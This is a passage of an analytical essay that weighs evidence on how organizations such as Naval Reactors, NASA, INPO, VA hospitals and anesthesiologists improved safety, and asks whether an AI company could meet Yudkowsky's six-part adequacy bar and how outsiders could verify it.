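The comparison has weaknesses. A shuttle has far thinner margins than a submarine because every extra pound reduces performance. NASA granted waivers when it couldn't redesign or replace a part, so the number of waivers partly reflects how hard the shuttle was to build. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld note that engineers had tried several fixes for the foam and all had failed. They also report that the Shuttle Program lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. This makes it hard to separate a lack of money from a lack of independence, especially as NASA let the people who were short of money decide how much to spend on safety.

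The board also had much better evidence about NASA than about the Navy. It investigated NASA for seven months. For the Navy, its endnotes mainly cite an interim benchmarking study by NASA and the Navy, presentations by an admiral, and a book by one of Rickover's former colleagues. NASA's briefings had described a cautious agency in which any employee could stop an operation, but the board found that this description didn't reflect reality. A similar investigation of the Navy might also have found gaps between how it was described and how it worked.

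Outsiders had identified NASA's weakness before the Columbia accident, and their warnings are better evidence than explanations offered in hindsight. The commission that investigated Challenger asked for an independent safety office. NASA created one but left much of the safety staff dependent on the programs for money, and GAO warned in 1990 that this compromised their independence. Review teams repeated the concern in 1999 and 2002. But in 1996 a standing advisory panel judged that handing more of the work to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks.

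NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. If investigators had chosen their model organizations in 2002 by counting recent disasters, the shuttle program might have qualified.

### A fivefold gap in launch failures

The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers review a launch from the design stage onward and write a formal letter stating whether the rocket is ready. They have no stake in the schedule or the cost. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for expendable rockets with this verification, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

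This comparison of similar rockets, only some of which were independently checked, is limited evidence that the checks improved reliability. The figures come from a briefing by the Aerospace Corporation itself, and the two groups of rockets were probably at different stages of development. New rockets fail more often, and the Aerospace Corporation bases its own forecasts on the principle that reliability improves as engineers find and correct defects.

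*Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) has the data to estimate how much this might matter. Chang, who worked for the Aerospace Corporation, notes that several new commercial rockets failed on early flights. The table groups his figures for the 1990s.

| Rockets, 1990–1999 | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Delta, both flying since the 1950s or 1960s | 148 | 7 | 4.7% |
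| Pegasus, Athena and Conestoga, all new | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| Titan | 38 | 5 | 13.2% |

The new rockets failed about four times as often as Atlas and Delta, a gap nearly as large as the fivefold one that the board credits to independent verification. Titan also casts doubt on the board's explanation. It was an old design and included the Air Force's main heavy rocket, yet it failed almost as often as the commercial rockets in the board's comparison. Verification may well have prevented failures, but measuring its effect would require comparing the same model of rocket, at the same stage of development, with and without verification.

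### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can make such machines safe. Charles Perrow started the dispute with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency water the reactor needed. Perrow concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

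Perrow's reasoning, now called normal accident theory, runs as follows:

1. Parts fail and people make mistakes in every large system.
2. If the parts interact in complex ways, some small failures will combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator can see.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack, the trouble will spread before anyone understands it.
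4. Extra safety devices add parts, and so create new ways for failures to combine.
5. Complexity calls for giving people on the spot the freedom to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled procedures. An organization can't fully do both.

He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, however well people run them, and that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

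The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin disputed the last step in particular. On an aircraft carrier, they saw a strict hierarchy loosen when planes began to land. Decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. La Porte and Paula Consolini titled their 1991 account *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized such findings as five habits: worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying attention to front-line work, preparing to recover from surprises, and deferring to expertise over rank.

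These studies rely mostly on close observation of people at work, a method that *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) credits with reviving the study of risky organizations. Observing one carrier that combines central control with local discretion is enough to refute the claim that no organization does. But showing that this combination prevents accidents would also require studying carriers that lack it.

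### A bear and a bomber

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because it was the case where the Berkeley group was most likely to be right. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and none of its weapons had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

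Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives, and in several of them a safeguard had created the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

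In January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, the site of a radar that watched for Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a bomber in the area so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If one of the bombs had exploded with its full nuclear force, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that the military often learned the wrong lesson from near misses, because officers protected their reputations and treated a narrow escape as proof that the system worked. The Columbia board used his words to say that the Shuttle Program had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success".

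La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how some unusual organizations worked and had never promised that those organizations would avoid accidents forever. A defender could add that the safeguards worked. At Thule the conventional explosives in the bombs detonated but, as the designers had intended, did not cause a nuclear explosion.

Sagan's archives support the claim that people overestimated how safe these weapons were. We can't tell from them how close the weapons came to disaster, because a near miss may have got past nine of ten safeguards or only two.

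The two theories conflict less than their authors suggest. If naval reactors had one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 would have a 62% chance of at least one accident in a century and would almost certainly have one within a thousand years. Perrow could call that accident inevitable while La Porte still called the organization extraordinarily reliable. They would have to name an accident rate to disagree about the Navy's record, which is still too short to test a low rate.

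### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after liftoff. As Chang describes it, engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4 without testing it for the new rocket's trajectory. The greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to handle. The main computer and its backup ran the same program, so both shut down, although no part had worn out or broken.

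Accidents of this kind are why Leveson complains that both camps confuse reliability with safety. More dependable parts don't prevent an accident in which every part does what its designers specified. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) adds that both camps define their terms too narrowly. An earlier version of the argument, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), concludes that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow, though, because she thinks engineers can design a whole system, including its managers and regulators, to stay within safe limits.

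Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has also criticized both sides. He points out that researchers never agreed on what counts as a high-reliability organization. Many ordinary airlines and chemical plants would qualify under the early Berkeley test, which counted catastrophes avoided. Later writers instead define the category by its members' habits. It is then circular to argue that careful habits cause reliability, because an organization must have those habits to qualify as highly reliable.

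Hopkins also disputes Perrow's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made much the same mistake. Engineers who understood the danger wrote memos about it, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, better management could have prevented an accident that Perrow thought was unavoidable.

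The defenders' best answer to Leveson is that the Navy programs are not really examples of what she criticizes. SUBSAFE's two goals are standards of safety, and she praises the program herself. Hopkins's complaint is harder to answer, but it applies to the general theory, not to any particular case. A historian can ask what changed after Thresher sank without first deciding which other organizations belong in the same category.

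The Navy's record doesn't refute Perrow either, because its engineers changed the two properties he worried about. The reactor's physics gives the crew time to think, which loosens the coupling, and the designers limited alarms and changes, which leaves fewer surprising interactions. Better technology and the money to build it did make these reactors safer. But Rickover's office also had the authority, which the builders of the Alfas and the shuttle lacked, to insist on that technology when something faster or cheaper was available.

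## Have other organizations managed to copy them?

Rickover had three decades in command, strong supporters in Congress and crews who had to obey orders. If his methods depend on all three, few other organizations can use them. American power companies, NASA and hospitals have each tried to copy the Navy or the airlines under other conditions, with very different results.

### Power companies inspect one another

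Nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects all the plants. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards on top of the government's. The companies had little to do with one another before then, but all of them had joined by the end of 1980. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, and he hired other veterans of Rickover's program.

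*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked by then:

1. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are power company employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come for that one inspection from companies other than the plant's owner.
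2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks at the site.
3. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. No site has received a 5 since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives, 26 of them in 2010, in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot.
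5. The owner writes down what it will do about each problem. INPO follows up, and other companies may lend the plant staff.

The public never sees the grades, though INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems.

Executives had several reasons to care about other companies' plants. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main history of INPO, is named for this shared risk. The companies also insured their plants through a jointly owned mutual insurer, so they all paid when one of them wrecked a reactor. The insurer charges less for plants with good INPO grades, and a company that left INPO would probably lose its coverage. And in 1979 most power companies had regional monopolies, so an executive could help a neighboring company without losing customers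 to it.

INPO took years to gain real power. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. When the company proposed a plan to restart it, a panel INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other executives took INPO's letters more seriously.

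The plants improved greatly. In 1985 the NRC counted almost 2.5 "significant events" per reactor, such as the failure of important safety equipment or a plant's unexpected response to a disturbance. The figure fell to about 0.1 in 1997 and 0.02 in 2008. Automatic reactor shutdowns fell from about 530 in 1985, more than five per reactor, to about 0.3 per reactor in 2008.

It is much less clear how much of this INPO caused. The figures start in 1985, when INPO was already five years old, so they don't show how the plants performed without it. Every company joined, so there are also no non-members to compare with. The government was making its own changes at the same time. NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) credits measures such as stationing at least two federal inspectors at each plant, and does not mention INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US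 Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's lobbying group, NEI, credits both INPO and the regulator, which is probably right. Owners also had a commercial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

Critics doubt that the plants became as safe as the averages suggest. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water. INPO had been inspecting the plant for about two decades, and the national average for significant events stayed below 0.1 that year.

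No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in about 4,500 reactor-years of operation. By the method used earlier for the Navy, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, so the true rate could still be nearly that high. The fall in smaller events is therefore better evidence of improvement than the absence of another meltdown.

INPO copied the Navy's attention to training, its frequent inspections and its blunt criticism. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold. But INPO did not copy Rickover's control over design. The companies kept the many different reactors they already owned, and the NRC kept the legal power to license and close them. The Navy's operating methods can evidently survive among civilians at private companies, even without one director in charge of everything.

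### NASA's new technical authority

NASA began studying the Navy's submarine programs in August 2002, six months before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. In July 2003, NASA's team suggested strengthening engineering organizations and giving independent technical and safety staff a larger role in critical decisions. The board investigating the accident then called for an independent technical authority.

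NASA made both changes. In 2003 it opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia, where engineers who don't work for a program can test that program's claims. It also created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and by about 2006 it had settled how they would work. These authorities have their own money and chain of command, and a program manager who wants to accept a risk to a crew needs their agreement. The authorities can take a dispute as far as the head of the agency.

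The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost no more crews. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 67%.

Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, was a harder test. It launched on June 5, 2024, with two astronauts for a mission of 8 to 14 days. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the crew lost the ability to maneuver as they approached the station, but they recovered control and docked. NASA spent the summer deciding whether they could safely return in the capsule, then brought it back empty in September. The astronauts came home in another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

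In February 2026 NASA released an investigation report that blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership missteps and "cultural breakdowns". NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said NASA had let its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. In a letter to staff that NASASpaceflight (2026) published, he said the mistakes in oversight went back to the start of the program and acknowledged that NASA had approved variances, which are similar to waivers. The Columbia board had described a similar problem 23 years earlier, in which managers who had to keep to a schedule also decided which risks to accept.

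NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a standing group of outside experts, identified another weakness. NASA's safety office could take charge of the investigation only if someone else at the agency declared a mishap. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that NASA did not declare one during the flight, and that for a long time it was unclear who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions.

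The panel took a while to reach this view. Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the panel's review of 2024 commended NASA's handling of the mission. The praise had some basis, because NASA chose the safer way home even though Boeing was confident in its capsule. In 2003, by contrast, managers had refused even to get pictures of Columbia's wing. So the reforms may have helped at the end of the mission without stopping NASA from launching a capsule that wasn't ready. The published investigation covers only one troubled program, so it can't show how often technical authorities have prevented trouble elsewhere.

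NASA copied the Navy's separate offices more closely than it copied the conditions that make them effective. SUBSAFE's managers can choose only from designs that the technical authority has already approved, while Boeing designed and owned Starliner. NASA was buying a service under a fixed-price contract, so its engineers knew less about the design and had less control over it. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will also leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that the panel fears the agency is losing the technical oversight it needs. More than 20 years after the reform began, NASA's summary of the panel's latest annual report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

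### High-reliability programs in hospitals

Hospitals have copied the vocabulary of high reliability more eagerly than any other industry. Most of their programs teach the five habits that Weick and Sutcliffe described. In *High-Reliability Health Care*, Chassin and Loeb (2013) urged hospitals to learn from airlines and nuclear plants, but acknowledged that no hospital was yet consistently excellent throughout.

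The largest attempt is at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs the public hospitals for former members of the US military. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes the pilot at one hospital in Missouri, where leaders walked the wards every day and staff learned to investigate the causes of errors. Between 2016 and 2018, reports of events that could have caused serious harm fell by 60%. Reports of less serious events rose by 59%, probably because staff became more willing to report them. The number of patients who suffered serious harm did not change significantly.

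The VA then introduced the program nationally, at 18 facilities from 2019, 54 more from 2020 and the last 67 from 2021. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared changes at the first 18 with changes at the other 121. It is the best controlled evidence available, although it was not a randomized trial. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found 11 suitable studies among 3,305 records. Only the VA study compared facilities that had adopted the program with facilities that had not.

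| Outcome | First 18 facilities | Other 121 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork score | up 4.87 | up 4.41 |
| Score for fair treatment of people who report errors | up 0.32 | down 0.60 |
| Score for openness about errors | up 4.95 | up 3.25 |
| Events that caused less serious harm | slight increase | decrease |
| Deaths and permanent injuries | no significant difference between the groups | |

Staff attitudes improved a little more at the first 18 facilities, and staff there reported more events. Patients were no less likely to die or suffer permanent injury. Recorded cases of less serious harm increased, but this is hard to interpret because these figures come from staff reports, and a program that persuades people to report errors will make a hospital look more dangerous.

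The comparison could also have missed a real benefit because the other 121 facilities started the same program one or two years later. For most of the period, Sawyer and colleagues were comparing hospitals that had the program with hospitals that had had it for slightly less time. Covid-19 arrived during the only year in which none of the other facilities had started. Deaths and permanent injuries from errors are also rare, so a study like this could easily miss a modest improvement.

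Morales and colleagues nevertheless conclude that high-reliability programs are associated with better patient safety. They rely partly on Lyren and colleagues' (2017) study of 32 children's hospitals, where serious safety events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days in three years. The study had no comparison hospitals, so the fall could reflect a general trend. Morales and colleagues also count the Missouri pilot as showing fewer serious events, although their own table shows no change.

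In another study of children's hospitals, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between how fully a hospital had adopted the methods and how many patients it harmed. They invited 95 hospitals and got usable data from 25. They found no significant link between a hospital's overall adoption score and harm. Hospitals that scored higher on safety culture, one component of that score, did harm fewer patients, but with several components to test, one such result could be luck. Staff at a safer hospital may also simply rate its culture more highly.

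These studies show that a hospital can adopt the training and language of high-reliability programs, and improve its survey scores, without a detectable fall in serious harm after several years. They don't prove that such programs are useless. The programs left out most of what the Navy used to enforce its methods, such as an independent office that can stop the work and a certificate that the organization can lose.

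### Safer anesthesia

Anesthesiologists had already achieved a much clearer improvement with narrower methods. In *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (2012), Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies and estimated that anesthesia alone killed 357 patients per million before the 1970s, 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

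The profession borrowed directly from aviation. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, adapted a technique that psychologists had developed to study mistakes by military pilots. He and his colleagues interviewed 47 anesthesia staff and collected 359 preventable incidents, 82% of which involved human error. Typical incidents included a breathing tube that came loose and a mix-up between syringes. These were specific faults with specific remedies:

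- Manufacturers built connectors that fit only the correct gas supply, and machines that would not deliver a mixture with too little oxygen.
- In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards that required a qualified person to stay with the patient and keep checking oxygen, breathing and circulation.
- Hospitals bought pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and sound an alarm when oxygen in the blood falls.
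- Around 1990, anesthesiologists began to rehearse emergencies in simulators, using a course based on airline crew training.

Researchers cannot say how much each change helped. Møller and colleagues in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. They reported in 1993 that staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but they found no significant difference in deaths or complications. At a rate of 52 anesthesia deaths per million patients, only about one such death would be expected among all the patients, so the trial was much too small to show whether oximeters prevent them.

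The timing also weakens the usual account, since most of the fall came before the 1986 standards. Better drugs and training must therefore deserve much of the credit. Bainbridge and colleagues also found that deaths from all causes during and soon after surgery fell about ninefold over the same decades, nearly as much as deaths from anesthesia alone did. Some of the fall in anesthesia deaths may therefore be due to a general improvement in surgery.

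The size of the improvement also depends on how an anesthesia-related death is defined. The figure of one death in 200,000 to 300,000 became famous after the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, repeated it in 2000. Two years later the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse counted about one in 13,000, partly because he included very sick patients. Anesthesia is much safer than it was in 1950, but the improvement is smaller than its admirers often suggest.

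### When copying works

Power companies and anesthesiologists had money at stake in their peers' mistakes. In the early 1980s, American anesthesiologists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, and their premiums dropped as claims fell. Their professional society studied insurers' files to find out what was injuring patients. A hospital has much less reason to worry about mistakes at other hospitals, because a fatal drug error at another hospital costs it almost nothing.

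Both groups could also measure their progress without relying entirely on people's willingness to report mistakes. Automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants and deaths in operating rooms are hard to hide, though doctors may disagree about the cause of a death. The VA had to judge its program largely by surveys and voluntary reports, both of which can improve without patients becoming any safer.

Expertise mattered as well. INPO's budget, which was $99 million in 2010, lets it pay salaries comparable to the industry's. It can therefore hire inspectors who have spent years running reactors and know as much as the people they inspect. A hospital can't get equivalent expertise from a training course.

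Companies that police themselves still need a regulator behind them. INPO had complained about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for more than two years when the NRC, the federal regulator, closed it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The banks badly underestimated the danger from falling house prices, and in 2008 the commission's chairman ended the program, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

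James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, lists five requirements for effective self-regulation: engaged chief executives, a focus on safety, support from the industry, accountability, and independence. INPO is only partly independent, since its board consists mainly of executives whose plants it grades. Ellis was cautious about using the model elsewhere. His talk at Stanford University's CISAC was titled *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry: Why Does It Work and Why Can't It Be Replicated?*

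After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the national commission that investigated the disaster recommended that the offshore oil industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO. The commission acknowledged that oil companies were more varied than power companies, used more kinds of technology and had more secrets to keep from competitors. They might also fear that cooperation would break antitrust law. But the power companies had also been fragmented before 1979, and one oil company's blowout had just damaged the whole industry. The commission insisted that the safety institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a long record of lobbying against stricter safety rules. In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

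## Do these successes answer the charge that the bar is unattainable and untestable?

American power companies and anesthesiologists achieved better safety records than anyone in their fields had before. An AI executive who hears that no institution has ever met the adequacy bar can rightly reply that a critic could once have said the same to those companies and doctors. But she also needs to know how likely her own company is to meet it, and how anyone could tell if it did.

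### What an existence proof is worth

A lack of past successes is strong evidence that something can't be done only if many people have tried. If an observer starts out considering every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after *n* attempts that all failed, the observer should put the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2), a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. That is 1% after 98 failures but 25% after two. No AI company has announced that it is trying to meet all six of Yudkowsky's dimensions, so the number of failed attempts is small and may be zero.

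The records of reactors, submarines and airlines show that organizations can sometimes meet a standard nobody has met before. They are much weaker evidence about any particular company. To see why, imagine an investor who assigns probabilities to three possibilities and then reads about Naval Reactors. The percentages are invented.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No institution can meet a safety standard that nobody has met before | 40% | 0% |
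| Some institutions can, but no AI company can meet this bar | 30% | 50% |
| AI companies can meet this bar, and one that tries hard has a 5% chance | 30% | 50% |
| **Chance that a given company will meet it if it tries hard** | **1.5%** | **2.5%** |

Naval Reactors' success rules out the first possibility. If that success was equally likely under the other two, the investor should divide the 40% between them in proportion to their earlier probabilities, according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Her confidence that AI companies can meet the bar rises from 30% to 50%, but the odds against any one company are still 39 to 1, down from about 66 to 1.

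Reading about more successes of the same kind would not raise her estimate of the company's chance above 2.5%, because they all refute a claim she has already dropped. To go higher, she needs to know how often institutions succeed when they try. If the 5% in her third possibility were 40%, her estimate would be 20%.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often such attempts succeed, because historians remember successes and famous failures and forget everyone else. Of five groups that copied the Navy or the airlines, or tried to police themselves, power companies and anesthesiologists clearly became safer, while NASA, the VA's hospitals and the investment banks have no clear success to show. But two successes in five attempts are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, and writers picked these five because each seemed to offer a lesson. Most of the five also aimed lower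 than Yudkowsky's bar.

A company could also meet the bar and still fail at its purpose. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a later conversation, Yudkowsky said his pessimism was mainly about technical problems rather than getting people to cooperate. He thought that even a few well-coordinated projects would have no way to stop somebody else from building a deadly AGI within months. Examples of good organization can't answer that worry, because the worry is that even a good organization wouldn't know how to prevent this.

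### A precedent for each dimension

For each of the six dimensions, the table gives the nearest precedent for the grade Yudkowsky calls adequate. A match is close if the institution did roughly what he asks, and partial if it did some of it or tried and failed in an important way.

| Dimension | Nearest precedent | Match | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Director of Naval Reactors | Close | Two politicians can remove the director |
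| Research closure | Secrecy at Naval Reactors | Close | Trade-secret law gives a company weaker protection |
| Strong operational security | American nuclear secrecy | Partial | Insiders took secrets out |
| Common good commitment | None | None | Candidates never gave up a comparable prize |
| Alignment mindset | Rickover's technical control | Partial | He could test a full-scale reactor on land first |
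| Requisite resources | The Manhattan Project | Close | A government at war paid for it |

The law on Naval Reactors shows that a government can put a technical expert in charge of a dangerous technology and keep one there for decades. Because Congress put the 1982 order into law, a president can't simply withdraw it, and notes in the U.S. Code show that it survived the 1999 reorganization of the Energy Department's nuclear work. But the order (Reagan Library, 1982) only preserved an arrangement that Rickover had already built, so it is stronger evidence that a law can protect trustworthy command than that a law can create it. MIRI also wants technical leaders to be able to destroy their work without interference, but a Naval Reactors director who tried that could lose the job as soon as both Secretaries agreed.

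Naval Reactors has the siloed information and shared acceptance of secrecy that Yudkowsky asks for under research closure. One reader of his text objected that secrecy breeds groupthink, because it leaves fewer people who understand a project well enough to warn against a stupid mistake. Naval Reactors partly addresses this by recording dissent and showing its secret safety analyses to outside reviewers from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another reader pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor. Federal law on nuclear secrets still binds a naval engineer who leaves. An AI company can rely on contracts and trade-secret law, but these don't stop a former employee from using general skills and experience at a competitor.

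The security record is worse. Jonathan Toebbe, a Naval Reactors engineer with a clearance, mailed a sample of restricted reactor data to a foreign government and offered to sell more. According to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*, an FBI agent posing as the buyer paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency for memory cards of reactor data. The FBI arrested him in October 2021, after the sample had already left the program, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a more serious breach. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and American officials did not find out for years.

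Yudkowsky asks for a two-year lead, and the Manhattan Project shows that a lead of that size is possible. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, even though Fuchs's spying helped shorten the gap. The project is the best precedent for resources, but that spying also makes it a leading example of failed security.

Rickover is the obvious precedent for alignment mindset. He expected things to go wrong, understood the technology in detail, and had enough support in Congress to overrule almost anyone. But Yudkowsky wants someone who can foresee failures that nobody has observed. It is hard to tell how good Rickover was at that, because he could let a prototype in Idaho fail before he sent a crew to sea.

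### The missing precedent

The common good commitment dimension has no real precedent. At the adequate grade, a project's leaders are committed in the long run to something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. In the short run, their first priority is to avoid destroying humanity or damaging its spirit.

Naval Reactors serves one country's military. The members of CAST made flying safer for everyone, but each airline stood to gain from that. Better candidates exist outside the cases examined so far:

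- The World Health Organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, for the benefit of everyone alive and everyone born since. But nobody taking part would have profited from keeping the disease.
- In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions the next year. They gave up some months of work on a few kinds of experiment.
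- In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs eventually. It wanted inspections and penalties in place first and kept making bombs in the meantime. The Soviet Union refused.

The American offer is the most similar precedent, because the United States had a decisive lead and a great deal to lose, but it is also the one that failed. No organization seems to have held power on the scale Yudkowsky has in mind and then given it up, or used it only with humanity's consent. That doesn't prove that none would, since hardly any have had the chance.

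No institution has met the bar on all six dimensions at once. Naval Reactors comes closest. It had a lead of more than three years over the Soviet Union, whose first nuclear submarine did not run on its reactor until 1958. But its security has failed at least once, and nobody designed it to serve humanity as a whole.

Meeting all six is much harder than meeting any one. A company with an independent, even chance of passing each dimension would pass all six only once in 64 tries. Some connections between dimensions would improve those odds, since a careful leader will probably hire careful staff, but others would worsen them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) divide the protection of research ideas into five levels. They think a company might need government help to reach the top two, which include isolated facilities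 and vetting to government standards. Yudkowsky requires vetting like that for a government security clearance even at his adequate grade, but he doubts that any body able to provide military-grade security could also have trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. A company that accepted such a partner could therefore raise its grade for security but lower its grade for command.

### What an outsider could check

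Bensinger thought most of the list should be "boxes to check". In the comments under Yudkowsky's text, he added that an adequate project would probably want to announce itself so that good researchers would know which project to join. An announcement is useful only if outsiders can verify it. They could verify much of it, but every dimension would still require some judgment.

| Dimension | What an outsider could check | What rests on judgment |
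|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Charter, contracts, who can remove whom, whether staff can erase the system | Whether each board member understands the danger |
| Research closure | Who has access to what, and how staff respond to a planted request for secrets | Whether staff believe in secrecy or only comply |
| Strong operational security | Isolated server room, guards, vetting records, results of staged break-ins | Whether a major government could still get in unnoticed |
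| Common good commitment | Written commitments, and past decisions that cost the company money | What leaders would do with overwhelming power |
| Alignment mindset | A written list of safety assumptions, with evidence for each | Whether the list includes the assumptions that matter |
| Requisite resources | Computing power, staff and money | How far ahead the company is of rivals that keep secrets |

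A reader called lc, commenting on Yudkowsky's text, proposed the check on secrecy. Managers promise an employee a bonus if he can get someone in another section to tell him something he has no right to know. The people he approaches pass if they report him and fail if they tell him. If they do neither, the result is mediocre. A background check is a poor substitute, because it mostly screens out likely spies and rule-breakers and won't identify someone who talks too much.

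Many leaks involve no spy, because employees can give away an idea in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for outsiders to acquire a company's research ideas, and the experts they consulted considered human weaknesses a highly feasible route even for unsophisticated adversaries. Among language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of ideas could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

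The RAND levels make a vague criterion, "strong security," testable by specifying the adversary. In earlier work on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, RAND rated 38 kinds of attack and set a level of defense for each class of attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the highest level as the ability to withstand the most capable governments. An inspector can find that a company falls short of that level and explain why.

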